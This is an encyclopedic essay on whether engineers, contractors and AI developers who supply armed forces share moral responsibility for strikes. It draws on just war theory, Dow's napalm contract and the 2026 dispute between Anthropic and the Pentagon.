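# Moral responsibility for supplying war: engineers, contractors and AI developers who build military technology

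## From supplier to strike: what it means to share responsibility

Armed forces buy much of what they use from private firms, which build aircraft and missiles, run kitchens and fuel depots, guard convoys and host the software officers use to plan operations. Philosophers of war, engineers, lawyers and the firms' own employees have debated whether, and how far, the people and firms who supply these goods and services are morally responsible for what governments and soldiers do with them.

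*The Ethics of Defense and Private Security Contracting*, a textbook chapter, divides contractors' work into weapons and engineering, logistics and running bases, and armed protection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *War* cites an estimate that up to a quarter of the people in a modern industrial state may have jobs connected with war. AI developers have joined this work recently. The Pentagon earmarked more than $5.8 billion in the last fiscal year for work with nine AI firms, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). The Boston public radio station WBUR (2026) discussed reports that the US military had used Anthropic's model Claude in its air attack on Iran.

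### One strike, five suppliers

In an invented case, during a war between two states, an air force fires a missile at a warehouse that its officers believe is full of rockets. Families who fled the fighting are living there, and the missile kills fourteen people. The officer who approved the strike had a surveillance report from the previous week that mentioned the families, but did not open it. In this debate, that officer, together with the armed forces and the state behind the decision, is called the principal, meaning the person or body that carries out the act to which others contribute.

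Tracing the strike back from the warehouse leads first to an engineer employed by the contractor that assembled the air force's targeting software. The engineer sits in the same room as the officers who use the software, training them, fixing faults and adapting it to local needs. A few days before the strike, the engineer changed a setting so that the software would accept images from a new type of drone. The engineer sees the same target lists as the officers and decides how to meet their requests, or whether to object. Real firms do send engineers to the front to help troops use, maintain and sometimes re-engineer a new system, as the chapter on contracting describes.

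The software runs an AI model from a different firm. The model processes thousands of reports and helps rank possible targets by priority, and it placed the warehouse near the top. That firm decided how to train and test the model, which requests it should refuse, and the terms of its license. Nobody at the firm chose the warehouse or knew that it was on a list.

A cloud host rents out the storage and computing power that all this runs on, as it does to hospitals and shops. It chooses its customers, writes the terms of use and can close an account, but it cannot read what customers keep on its machines.

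The bolts in the missile's casing came from a fastener manufacturer that also supplies civil aircraft builders. The firm knows that this order is for a missile manufacturer. It decides whether to accept the order and how carefully to make the bolts, but it never learns where any missile goes.

A caterer feeds everyone on the base under a contract that fixes the hours and the number of meals. The caterer chose to bid, set the price and hired the staff. Pilots, clerks and mechanics eat the same lunch, and the caterer has no say in what any of them does afterwards.

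The bolts, the storage and the AI model are dual-use, meaning that they have both civilian and military uses, but the missile is not. Suppliers use this distinction themselves. In the interviews with commercial AI firms behind *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025), no interviewee called the ethics of military use an absolute deal breaker, but one expected to refuse to build things "of a uniquely military capability". However, "dual-use" describes a product, and a supplier can know much more about a particular sale. A supplier that licenses a general AI model for a system that ranks targets knows that this sale is for a military use, even though the model is dual-use. Aaron Fichtelberg argues in *Applying the Rules of Just War Theory to Engineers in the Arms Industry* (2006) that designing dual-use equipment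 is wrong if the designers know that its use is specifically or primarily not peaceful.

### Cause, blame, complicity and liability

Asking whether the five suppliers are "responsible" for the fourteen deaths raises several questions at once, and much of the disagreement comes from people answering different ones.

Causing a harm means helping to bring it about, and it requires no fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion with no reason to expect one. That person caused the explosion but may not be to blame for it. Similarly, if the maker of fasteners had sold its bolts to a wholesaler with no idea that any would end up in a missile, it would still have helped cause the strike on the warehouse, because its bolts held the missile's casing together in flight.

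Blameworthiness means deserving moral criticism for an act, and it requires some knowledge of the act and some control over it. Both conditions are disputed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* explains that philosophers disagree about whether a person must be aware of doing wrong to deserve blame, and whether anyone is responsible for consequences they did not foresee. The officer with the unopened report shows why a strict answer is hard to accept. The officer did not know about the families, but only because the officer had not read an available report. Most people would blame the officer anyway, and the same reasoning applies to any supplier who avoids finding out.

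Someone can also be to blame without causing harm. In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, McMahan (2005) tests theories of self-defence with the case of a villain who aims a gun at you and squeezes the trigger, not knowing that the gun is empty. The villain poses no actual threat but is plainly to blame. Now suppose that the AI developer's own tests had shown that its model mistook shelters for arms depots, and that the firm hid the result to win the contract. Suppose too that the system was down on the day of the strike, so the officers drew up their list by hand. The developer would then have contributed nothing to these deaths, but it would still deserve blame for hiding the result and for its willingness to risk other people's lives.

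Complicity is responsibility for contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's *On complicity and compromise* (2017) distinguishes it both from carrying out a wrong together and from connections that have no effect on the wrong. People who carry out a wrong together are co-principals, and each bears full responsibility for the result. If the contractor's engineer had helped the officers choose the warehouse, the engineer would have been a co-principal. If the caterer hears about the strike a month later and tells the officers to think no more of it, the remark is ugly, but it is not complicity because the strike is already over. Whether the caterer's meals contributed to the strike is a harder question, which depends on how close and how essential a contribution must be.

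Some philosophers think complicity doesn't require a causal contribution. They hold people responsible for what they knowingly take part in, even if their part made no difference. The legal philosopher John Gardner found this puzzling, and asked how his hands could get dirty if the wrongdoing was out of his hands. This question matters to any supplier whose competitors were ready to fill the same order.

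Lepora and Goodin also separate complicity from blame, and they do so with a formula. As *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of their 2013 book, sets it out:

blame for complicity = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility here depends on how freely the supplier acted and what it knew about its contribution and about the wrong. Badness measures the principal's wrong, contribution measures the supplier's part in it, and shared purpose measures how far the supplier wanted what the principal wanted. Nobody can put real numbers into the formula, but it still shows how these factors combine. Responsibility multiplies everything else, so a supplier with none bears no blame, however large its contribution. Suppose the cloud host learns that its customer keeps striking homes by mistake, tries to close the account, and is ordered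 under an emergency law to keep the machines running. The host is complicit because it knows and contributes, but it is not to blame because it had no choice. Under the formula, "we never wanted that" is a weak excuse, because without shared purpose the second half of the sum is zero but the first half remains.

Complicity does not settle what a supplier should do, either. On Lepora and Goodin's account, a person may choose to be complicit in one wrong, and even be blameworthy for it, because the alternative was worse. The engineer might stay with a careless unit because the unit would hit more homes without someone to correct the software. Lepora and Goodin would still call the engineer's contribution an evil, though a lesser one than leaving.

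Liability means having lost a protection one would otherwise have, such as immunity from being sued, punished or attacked. In law it can arise without fault. Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for the harm its product does even if it took every precaution. Fichtelberg thinks such a rule quite unsuitable for weapons, which exist to do harm, though he denies that designers can disclaim responsibility for how people use what they design.

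The moral version of liability concerns force. McMahan counts a person as liable to be killed if killing them would neither wrong them nor violate their rights, and he thinks this can be true of someone who deserves no harm. His example is a careful driver whose well-kept car goes out of control through bad luck and heads for a pedestrian, who can save herself only by destroying the car. The driver is blameless but chose to drive, knowing that it carried a tiny risk to others, and McMahan thinks this choice is enough to make the driver liable.

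International law uses a narrower test for civilians in war. The International Committee of the Red Cross wrote its guidance partly because armed forces had begun to hand military functions to private contractors. Under that guidance, which Every Casualty's *Civilians participating in hostilities* summarises, a civilian loses protection only by an act that is likely to cause a specified kind of harm, causes it directly in one step, and is meant to help one side against the other. An engineer who prepares the software for one particular strike might meet the test. One who does routine repairs probably would not. Kellogg's *Guerrillas, Terrorists, Contractors, and Voters* also includes contractors' technical representatives among the civilians whom the Geneva Conventions protect. The textbook chapter therefore goes too far when it says that engineers deployed to the front legally become hostile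 combatants.

Blame and liability to attack can therefore fall on different people. The engineer who honestly believed the warehouse was full of rockets might be a lawful target while preparing the strike, but the executive who hid the failed test while working at a desk in another country would not be.

Complicity in a strike does not by itself make a supplier liable to attack, and the distinction matters in practice. If any contribution to an unjust war cost people their right not to be killed, the quarter of the population in war-related industries could become targets, along with many taxpayers and voters. If only a large share of responsibility counted, many soldiers would also be exempt, because they are frightened, ineffective or badly informed. The *War* entry calls this the responsibility dilemma, and it remains one of the central problems in the ethics of war.

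### Just cause and just conduct

A supplier may object to the war itself as well as to a particular strike, and the ethics of war treats the two separately. Just cause, in the broad sense used here, covers whether a state may fight a war at all (in Latin, *jus ad bellum*). The traditional conditions are a grave enough injury to avert, a legitimate authority, a right intention, a reasonable chance of success, proportionate harm and no less harmful alternative. Just conduct (*jus in bello*) covers how a state fights. Soldiers must distinguish military targets from civilians, must not cause civilians harm out of proportion to the military gain, and must choose the least harmful means that will achieve their aim.

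The warehouse strike is wrong as conduct, and would be wrong even if the air force's country were defending itself against invasion. A supplier can likewise object to how a war is fought without objecting to the war itself, or the reverse. If the caterer believes the war is naked aggression, more careful targeting will not meet the objection, and the natural course is to stop serving that customer. If the AI developer supports the war but thinks officers approve ranked targets too fast to check them, it might withdraw the model from targeting and keep supplying it for translation or logistics.

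Fichtelberg bases his account of engineers' duties on this division. Just cause mainly concerns engineers' choice of employer, including whom the employer sells to. He thinks engineers carry this responsibility only "in a very weak sense", since nobody consults them before a war. Just conduct concerns more directly the projects they accept and the weapons they design. He argues that some weapons are cruel or indiscriminate by nature, and that no cause makes it right to build them.

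Traditional theorists judge soldiers' conduct separately from the justice of their war, and hold that soldiers who fight by the rules do no wrong even in an unjust war. Critics known as revisionists reply that a strike is proportionate only if the military gain is worth the civilian deaths, and that an aggressor's gains are not worth any. If the revisionists are right, a firm that sells an aggressor more accurate missiles cannot justify the remaining civilian deaths by pointing to the civilians its accuracy spares. The firm may have made an unjust war less bad, but it has not made any part of that war proportionate.

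### Two arguments

Two positions dominate the debate over suppliers.

According to the "just a supplier" defence, providing a product or service to a military does not make the provider morally responsible for how the military uses it. On this view, the decision to use force belongs to political leaders and commanders, who have the authority to make it and must answer for it.

According to the "picking your battles" argument, suppliers are free to choose whom they supply, with what and on what terms, so they are responsible for the uses they could foresee when they chose. The commander's responsibility does not remove theirs, because more than one party can be responsible for the same wrong.

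A column in The Washington Times (2026) summarised the defence in February of that year, when Anthropic was seeking limits on military use of its model. It argued that elected leaders and their appointees, unlike private contractors, answer to voters for the use of force. Someone who takes that view can accept that bolts and software help to cause deaths, because the disagreement is over blame and complicity.

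"Picking your battles" is a convenient label for the opposing argument, which has no settled name, though the idea is familiar. Fichtelberg holds engineers responsible for choosing their employers and the weapons they develop, and a former aerospace engineer titled a blog post on the subject *ethical engineering means choosing your work* (2018).

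## The "just a supplier" defence

People who defend military suppliers tend to mix four arguments. The first is that the officer who orders a strike chooses freely, so responsibility does not pass back to the supplier. The second is that elected leaders, not companies, have the authority to decide on force. The third is that a supplier cannot know the facts that justify an operation, and the fourth is that a general tool has no purpose until someone uses it. These arguments rest on different premises, so one may apply to a supplier when the others do not. Dow Chemical used several of them to defend making napalm during the Vietnam War.

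### Dow Chemical and napalm

Napalm is a jellied fuel that sticks to whatever it hits and burns. Armed forces had used it since the Second World War, and Dow did not invent it. In 1965 the US Air Force developed a new formula containing polystyrene. Dow was a leading producer of that plastic, and the Air Force asked it to bid for a contract. According to the history website The Pop History Dig, a small group of workers mixed the three ingredients at Dow's plastics plant in Torrance, California. Protesters gathered at Dow's New York offices in May 1966, and demonstrators later confronted its recruiters on campuses across the country.

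Dow's president, H. D. Doan, answered the company's critics in a company publication in 1967. Dow made napalm, he wrote, because a company should produce what "our fighting men need" in wartime if it can. He said money had little to do with it, since the contract had brought in about $5 million the year before, less than half of one per cent of sales. Critics had compared Dow with the German industrialists who pleaded at Nuremberg that they had only followed orders. Doan rejected the comparison because the American government, unlike Hitler's, represented its people and responded to them. He also quoted a letter from Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, denying that American forces used napalm indiscriminately.

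Doan wrote that the board had reconsidered the contract and found that there "could be no other choice". He meant no other acceptable choice, because nobody had forced Dow to bid. International Business Times' *The Smell Of Napalm On 'Mad Men'* recounts that other companies had made napalm for the government and dropped out until Dow was the only producer left. By contrast, Dow states on its web page *Agent Orange* that the government compelled it to produce that herbicide, used in the same war, under the Defense Production Act of 1950 and strictly controlled its specifications and use. Real compulsion is a stronger excuse than any of the four arguments, because it removes the freedom that blame requires. Dow did not have that excuse for napalm, so Doan had to defend the company's decision to supply it.

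### The officer's free choice

Someone who acts freely and knows what they are doing is responsible for the consequences. The officer who orders a strike acts freely and knowingly, so the deaths are the officer's responsibility, and the people who built the missile only made them possible.

The classic argument comes from the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. They held that the "free, deliberate, and informed intervention of a second person" normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility, so long as the two are not acting in concert. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), a law journal article, traces this doctrine to the idea that an act governed by one person's will cannot also be somebody else's doing. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the doctrine to a supplier in *Kennedy (No 2)*. A man had handed a drug user a syringe, and the user injected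 himself and died. The judges held that the supplier had not caused the injection, because the user had made a voluntary and informed decision to inject himself.

Honoré also gave a reason for wanting such a limit, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* illustrates with a student who passes an examination. The student's parents, teacher and doctor all helped, but if each of them counted equally as the author of the success, it would no longer be specially the student's. The same is true of failures and crimes. Without a limit on responsibility, the maker of the missile's bolts and that maker's bank would be as responsible for the fourteen deaths in the warehouse as the officer.

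However, Hart and Honoré were asking who caused a harm, and the law also holds people responsible for helping. Their formula leaves out people who act in concert, and the criminal lawyer Glanville Williams, who defended a similar doctrine, made the same exception for accomplices. In a University of Chicago dissertation, Capps sets out the conventional explanation, which the legal scholar Sanford Kadish gave in 1985. Another person's voluntary act stops a helper from counting as the one who committed the crime, so the law uses complicity as a separate way to hold the helper guilty. A getaway driver goes to prison even though the robbers act freely and the driver does not rob the bank. Similarly, the officer's free choice shows that the supplier did not do the killing, but the supplier may still have been complicit in it.

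The choice also has to be informed. The officer in the warehouse case freely chose to destroy a store of rockets, but did not know that this would kill fourteen people who had fled the fighting. If the AI model's ranking contributed to the mistake, the developer cannot use the officer's choice as a defence, because its own product misinformed the officer. The officer was also at fault for not opening the surveillance report, but that does not cancel the developer's fault. Oddly, then, the argument protects suppliers better when a customer deliberately commits an atrocity with equipment that works than when a faulty product misleads a well-meaning customer.

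Even on the narrow question of causation, courts do not always treat a later voluntary act as breaking the link between an earlier act and the harm. *Novus Actus and Beyond* gives the example of a police officer who shoots at a suspect and kills a hostage the suspect is using as a shield. The shot is voluntary and can make the police liable for negligence, but the suspect remains responsible for the death. The philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed a different test, under which the more expectable someone's behaviour is, the less likely it is to break the causal connection. This test weakens a missile manufacturer's defence, since armed forces buy missiles to fire them.

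Feinberg also asked how much prompting the second person needed. An act belongs more fully to someone who needed little, and an air force already at war needs none from a firm that sells bolts. Feinberg's test therefore makes a supplier's responsibility a matter of degree, depending on how predictable the use was and how far the supplier's own act explains it.

### The authority of elected leaders

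Almost everyone in this debate agrees that people who answer to voters should control a democracy's armed forces. Some conclude that a company takes a share of that control when it attaches conditions to what it sells, although voters did not elect its executives and cannot remove them. On this view, suppliers should provide whatever the government lawfully asks for, and the people with the authority to decide how it is used are responsible for that use.

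This argument became prominent in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, a nonprofit that promotes American leadership in AI policy, made the argument in a Washington Times column. He gave the example of Ford, which built thousands of B-24 bombers at its Willow Run plant during the Second World War and never asked to review the target lists. He added that nobody asks the baker who supplies a mess hall to approve the rules of engagement. A few days later Amy Zegart, a foreign policy scholar at the Hoover Institution, asked whether a company "elected by nobody", with its own values and global investors, should dictate conditions for protecting American lives.

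Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, took the argument furthest. In Angelo's *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (2026), he says that defence companies that go beyond what the law requires in choosing whom to work with are asking for a "corporatocracy". He also argues that even a ban on targeting innocent civilians leaves someone to decide who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting, and that a supplier that wrote the ban into its contract would have a say in those decisions. Luckey supported the Pentagon's decision to blacklist Anthropic, and Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026) reports that he would have gone further.

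Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told staff on 3 March 2026, days after the company reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, "You do not get to make operational decisions", according to a person familiar with the meeting whom NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions* cites. He said the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's technical expertise but did not want its opinion on whether particular military actions were good ideas. According to Business Today's *OpenAI's Sam Altman addresses staff over Pentagon deal* (2026), he added that employees might approve of the strike on Iran and disapprove of the invasion of Venezuela, but that they "don't get to weigh in on that". In these remarks Altman described the customer's terms, which OpenAI chose to accept, and did not claim that OpenAI bears no responsibility.

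The economist David Henderson, in *Should People Be Free To Deal with the Department of War?*, replied to Zegart that Anthropic was stating its own limits, not dictating policy. The Pentagon was free to find another supplier, and did. Henderson compared the company to someone who is considering joining the army but worries about how it will use them. Nobody elects recruits either, and nobody thinks that a person who stays out of the army has seized power over defence policy. Henderson thinks the freedom to refuse makes governments more accountable, because a government that cannot find enough volunteers cannot fight. Elections give weaker control. Lyndon Johnson, for example, beat Barry Goldwater in 1964 as the less warlike candidate and then bombed North Vietnam.

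The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026), in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, accuses Luckey of conflating two claims under the phrase "believe in democracy". Democracy requires that the public choose its leaders and that those leaders decide on national security, but it does not require private people to hand over their labour and products for any purpose, on whatever terms the government sets. Wiblin thinks a state with that power over its citizens would be less democratic, and gives China and North Korea as examples.

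These replies succeed against the claim that refusing a job overrules a government. They also work for contract terms that both sides sign, since a government exercises its authority when it accepts a condition. However, Henderson's comparison with recruits gives less support to a supplier's continuing control. People may decline to enlist, but once enlisted they cannot choose among lawful missions. Henderson's argument also depends on there being another supplier. By 1967 Dow was the only company making napalm, so its refusal would have constrained the Air Force more than a recruit's refusal constrains the army.

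Wiblin also cites a YouGov and Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to back AI companies' restrictions on military use as to say that the military should use the tools however it wants. Luckey's claim is about who holds legitimate authority, and the poll is weak evidence on that point because public support for a company's policy does not give the company authority.

None of these replies removes the practical problem with giving suppliers vetoes. A commander needs to know before an operation that the software will work during it. If many suppliers each have a list of forbidden uses, planners have to check every list, and a disagreement about what a clause means may arise at a critical moment. Wiblin accepts that this worry could be a good reason for the government to end its contract with Anthropic and choose a supplier that is easier to work with, though he notes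 that the contract did not allow Anthropic to cut the military off suddenly. The problem is worst for products that a supplier can switch off remotely. It is much smaller when a firm declines to bid, or settles its conditions before anyone depends on the product.

Even if Luckey is right that suppliers should never attach conditions, it doesn't follow that they bear no responsibility. Elected leaders bear responsibility for the use of force, but the defence depends on the stronger claim that only they bear it. A contractor who demolishes a building knowing that people are asleep inside is to blame, even if only the city council has the authority to approve the demolition.

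The argument also requires the supplier to judge for itself whether this government deserves such deference. Doan admitted this. He thought it highly improbable that despotic leaders would take over the United States, but wrote that Dow would stop supporting the government if they did. A supplier that would withdraw support in some circumstances has to keep checking whether they have arisen.

### What the supplier cannot know

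Whether a strike is justified depends on who is in the building, what threat they pose and what else the commander could have done. Armed forces keep much of this secret, for good reasons. A supplier therefore has no basis for judging the strike, and since blame requires some knowledge, it isn't to blame for judging wrongly. Leamer makes a version of this argument by asking why a software engineer in San Francisco should have more say over a mission than the generals on the ground. Doan used it too, citing McNamara and the country's top general, and letters from soldiers who said napalm had saved American lives.

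The argument is sound for single operations, since nobody at Dow could have known whether a particular raid on a village was justified. But a supplier can know what its product does and how its customer habitually uses it, and a good deal about napalm was public before Dow bid in 1965. HistoryNet cites a New York Times report that diners at a Saigon hotel could watch government planes dropping napalm across the river, and a photograph, published in London in March 1964, of a Vietnamese baby with napalm burns.

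Doan's sources were also less reassuring than he suggested. McNamara's letter came from the customer, whose conduct was in question. It said the military took as much care to protect civilians as it could without "hamstringing" its operations, which amounts to telling Dow that the military accepted some harm to civilians in order to use napalm. The soldiers' letters were good evidence that napalm protected soldiers, but they contained little about who else it burned.

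A supplier that cannot tell whether an operation is justified has no basis for assuming that it is. If the possible harm is grave, this uncertainty is a reason to ask questions and perhaps to limit what it sells, neither of which requires access to secret intelligence. A supplier can also set red lines, which rule out a whole category of use in advance, such as weapons that choose and attack targets without human approval. Ignorance is a good reason not to judge missions one at a time, but it is a poor reason not to set general conditions like these, because they don't depend on the facts of any one operation.

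### A tool with no purpose of its own

Leamer's list of things that industry has supplied without asking for a veto includes radar, jet engines, GPS and food. A further argument applies to the more general items on the list. Bread feeds whoever eats it, and a navigation signal guides ambulances as well as bombers. On this argument, a maker who designs something for everyone has no harmful purpose, and any harmful purpose is the user's. The maker of bread should be responsible only for whether it is safe to eat.

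The napalm contract shows the limit of this argument. Dow made more than 800 products, Doan wrote, from measles vaccine to brake fluid. Polystyrene was one of them, and as long as Dow sold it to anyone who wanted it, the company could fairly say that the plastic had no particular purpose. The other main ingredients of the new napalm, benzene and gasoline, were just as ordinary. But at Dow's Torrance factory, workers mixed them to a military formula, for one customer, into something whose only use was to burn people and things.

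This step is harder to see in software, because a general AI model and one adapted for an army may look alike. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) draws on lawsuit documents showing that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review article, the published constitution that sets out how Claude should behave does not govern the version that Anthropic supplies to the Defense Department. If a firm changes its model's refusals at a military customer's request, it has a weaker claim to be selling everyone the same thing.

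On Lepora and Goodin's formula, lacking a harmful purpose is also only part of an excuse. When a shopkeeper sells a kitchen knife to a customer who is shouting about killing a neighbour, what the shopkeeper knows about that sale matters more than the fact that knives are general-purpose tools.

### Which suppliers the arguments excuse

In the warehouse strike, the caterer has the best claim to the defence. Lunch is a very general product, the caterer knows nothing about targets, and the officer would have made the same decision without lunch. The contractor's engineer has the worst claim. The engineer sees the target lists and adapts software meant to help choose targets, so appeals to ignorance or to the tool's generality are weak. The engineer can still point out that the officer chose freely, but this only shows that someone else gave the order.

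The remaining suppliers can use only some of the arguments. The fastener manufacturer sells an ordinary product and can truthfully say it knew nothing about the warehouse, but it knew this order of bolts was for missiles. The cloud host rents the same machines to hospitals and cannot read what its customers store on them, so it can claim both that its service is general-purpose and that it doesn't know how the machines are used. If a newspaper then reports that the air force is using those machines to plan strikes on homes, the host can no longer claim ignorance, although its service is still general-purpose.

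An AI developer's defence depends largely on its tests. If its model mistakes shelters for arms depots and the developer could not reasonably have discovered this, it can plead ignorance, even though the officer's choice was badly informed. If the developer found the fault and hid it, it can neither plead ignorance nor argue that the officer made an informed choice.

The argument from elected leaders works differently because it depends on the customer, not the product. If the air force belongs to a dictatorship, all five suppliers, from the engineer to the caterer, lose this argument, and the other three arguments are unaffected. If the air force belongs to a democracy, all five can use the argument equally. That is a reason to doubt that it settles who is to blame, because it would treat the engineer, who knew the most and was closest to the strike, the same as the caterer.

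Dow's best argument for this defence was that it was supplying the elected government of its own country. Yet Doan did not use that to disclaim responsibility. He thought business should not debate specific foreign policy decisions, but he wrote that Dow had "made a moral judgment" about the government's long-range goals and supported them. Critics had asked whether the company would stand judgment for that choice if history proved it wrong, and Doan answered that it would.

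## The "picking your battles" argument and the contractor analogy

Doan conceded the starting point of the opposing argument when he accepted that Dow would have to stand judgment for supplying napalm. Dow didn't drop the napalm, but it chose to bid for the contract. The "picking your battles" argument applies the same reasoning to everyone who supplies armed forces.

### The argument in steps

1. Whoever freely chooses a customer, a project and the terms of supply is responsible for that choice, in light of what they could have foreseen when they made it.
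2. Military suppliers usually have this choice. They can refuse, or ask for different terms, at a cost they can bear, and so have more freedom than a soldier under orders.
3. Suppliers can foresee some of the wrongful uses of what they supply.
4. If they supply it anyway, they share responsibility for those uses, and the user's later decision does not cancel their share.

Suppose an air force asks a firm for software that ranks targets. Newspapers have reported that this air force hit two refugee camps in the past year because its officers approve each target within seconds. The firm could decline, or insist that officers check each target against recent surveillance. Instead it sells the software as requested, and the officers hit a third camp. The officers are responsible for the strike, but that doesn't change what the firm knew when it signed or what else it could have done.

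The firm is responsible for the deaths, and not only for signing the contract, because the risk of such deaths is what made signing wrong. If the officers had used the software to blackmail a politician, which nobody could have predicted, the firm would not be responsible for the blackmail.

The argument therefore depends largely on what "foresee" means. Almost any product can help someone do wrong, and if foreseeing that possibility were enough, the caterer in the warehouse case would be responsible for every crime committed by the pilots it fed. For the argument to work, the supplier must have a specific reason to expect the wrong, such as the customer's record, the nature of the product or a contract that permits the abuse.

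Whether suppliers have a choice depends on what refusing would cost them. Commercial AI firms behave as if they have one. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* found that they see the Pentagon as an attractive customer but prefer contracts they can negotiate and adjust over time. Michigan Public's *Hegseth threatens to blacklist Anthropic over 'woke AI' concerns* (2026) reports that the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in the summer of 2025. When Anthropic resisted the Pentagon's terms the following February, it could afford to lose a defence contract, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had pointed out that its revenue had grown since it took its stand. A shipyard whose only customer is the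 navy has much less freedom to refuse.

The customer can also penalise a supplier that refuses. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, the law Dow cites for Agent Orange, or to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The label would require many other companies that work with the Pentagon to certify that they did not use Claude in their workflows. The Pentagon did apply the label, which Arnet (2026), in *Claude vs. The Pentagon*, notes also endangered Anthropic's contracts with other defence contractors. Unlike a legal order, a threat to its income leaves the supplier a choice, and how far the threat excuses the supplier for complying depends on what it would be helping to do.

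The argument does not imply that the supplier is as blameworthy as the user. On Lepora and Goodin's formula, the firm in the refugee camp case would normally deserve less blame than the officers, because it contributed less. Occasionally the supplier may deserve more blame, for example when a developer hides a failed test and an officer trusts the product.

It also does not follow that supplying armed forces is wrong. Someone responsible for a choice must be able to justify it, and a supplier may be able to. A firm that arms a country resisting invasion can foresee that some of that country's soldiers will commit crimes, since some soldiers in every large army do. It may still be right to sell if the help prevents a much greater wrong and the firm takes reasonable care over what it sells and to whom. The philosopher John Forge thinks that nobody should design weapons at all, but the need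 to justify a choice does not support a ban. A firm that refuses to help the invaded country may have to justify that choice too.

Finally, the numbered argument is only about supplying war, so it gives suppliers no authority over war. Feldman's *War and Privatization* (2011) distinguishes authorising war, which means deciding that force will be used and by whom, from supplying it, which means carrying out authorised tasks. Feldman argues that only public bodies may authorise war.

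### The builder

Both sides of this debate compare military suppliers with other people who work under contract. A well-known example comes from Kevin Smith's film *Clerks* (1994), in which two shop assistants, Randal and Dante, discuss the end of *Return of the Jedi*, where rebels blow up the half-built Death Star, a space station that can destroy planets. Randal thinks the Empire must have hired plumbers and roofers to finish it, and that the rebels therefore killed innocent workers who had families to feed and no politics.

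A customer who is a roofer disagrees, and says that a roofer's politics matter a great deal when choosing jobs. He was once offered double pay to reshingle a house quickly, but turned the job down when he learned that the owner was a gangster. He passed it to a friend, who died when a rival family attacked the house. He concludes that anyone who worked on the Death Star knew the risks.

The roofer is right that contractors choose their jobs, but his story is about danger to himself. It may show that his friend accepted a risk of being shot, but not that the friend did anything wrong. Few people would say that mending the roof made the friend responsible for the gangster's murders. Passing the job to a friend would also have been odd if the roofer had objected to it on moral grounds.

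The builders of the Death Star differ because they were building the weapon itself. *Chasing Kevin Smith* (2015), a chapter in a book on philosophy and *Star Wars*, uses this to distinguish them from the innocent victims of terrorist attacks. The Patheos blog post *Within weeks they'll be re-opening the shipyards* (2016) adds that the builders of the second Death Star must have known what they were building, because everyone knew that the first had destroyed a planet. According to the post, force or real hunger would reduce their responsibility, but even forced workers must hinder the project, by sabotage if necessary. That demand is too strong if sabotage would get the workers or their families killed.

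Even if the builders were complicit, that would not settle whether the rebels were permitted to kill them. In a journal symposium, McMahan says that his theory makes some civilians liable to attack in principle but very rarely permits deliberate attacks on them. Randal may therefore be right to worry about the builders' deaths even if he is wrong to call them innocent.

A cloud host that rents ordinary storage to an air force is much like the roofer, since it provides a general service to a customer who may be doing wrong. A firm that adapts an AI model to rank targets is more like the builders of the Death Star. Unlike the roofer, who finishes the job and leaves, a software firm may host, repair and update its product for years. Each update gives the firm another chance to reconsider.

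The roofer also knew whose house it was, whereas a software firm may reach the customer through another company. The US military used Anthropic's Claude in its raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Axios reports that this use came about through Anthropic's partnership with the software company Palantir. A firm in that position has to choose its partners as carefully as its customers.

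### The arms maker

An arms maker is a closer match for the firm that adapts its software to rank targets, because it builds things for killing and knows its customer may use them. Fichtelberg (2006) used this case to argue that the ethics of war applies to engineers as well as to soldiers. He found that Lockheed Martin's ethics code covered honest business practice but not how customers used the company's weapons. The codes of the main engineering societies addressed public safety but left out the particular problems of designing things meant to do harm.

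Fichtelberg expects engineers to object that their duty is to their employer, and that an engineer who designs a worse product for reasons of conscience is just a bad employee. He replies that duties to an employer are real but can give way to weightier ones, which is why people admire some whistle-blowers. Soldiers have not been able to excuse war crimes by citing orders since the Nuremberg trials, and he thinks "my manager wanted it" is no better as a moral defence for an engineer.

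Fichtelberg calls most engineers' responsibility "second order", by analogy with the criminal law on accomplices. An engineer who designs machinery for a cigarette factory, knowing what tobacco does, accepts some responsibility for the effects, and so does someone who sells weapons to a street gang. By the same reasoning, an engineer choosing an employer should ask whether the firm sells to aggressive governments and whether its work makes war more likely. Fichtelberg admits that these questions often have no clear answer and that no procedure will settle them.

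He places weapons on a scale. At one end are biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, which he thinks nobody can use justly and so nobody should design. Further along are "morally mixed" weapons, which soldiers can use properly only in rare circumstances. His examples are napalm, which he thinks was acceptable against fortified gun positions in the Second World War, and landmines, which he thinks may be defensible in the sealed zone between North and South Korea. An engineer working on a mixed weapon has to ask whether misuse is common enough to make its designer responsible. This is close to the foreseeability test in the numbered argument, with the reason to expect harm coming from the nature of the weapon.

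Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for this scale, since governments say they keep them mainly to deter attack. Fichtelberg allows that a designer might escape blame if nobody ever used the weapon, but replies that the designer has no control over whether it is used. Someone who believes that deterrence works will not find this reply decisive, because on that view the weapon prevents wars without anyone firing it.

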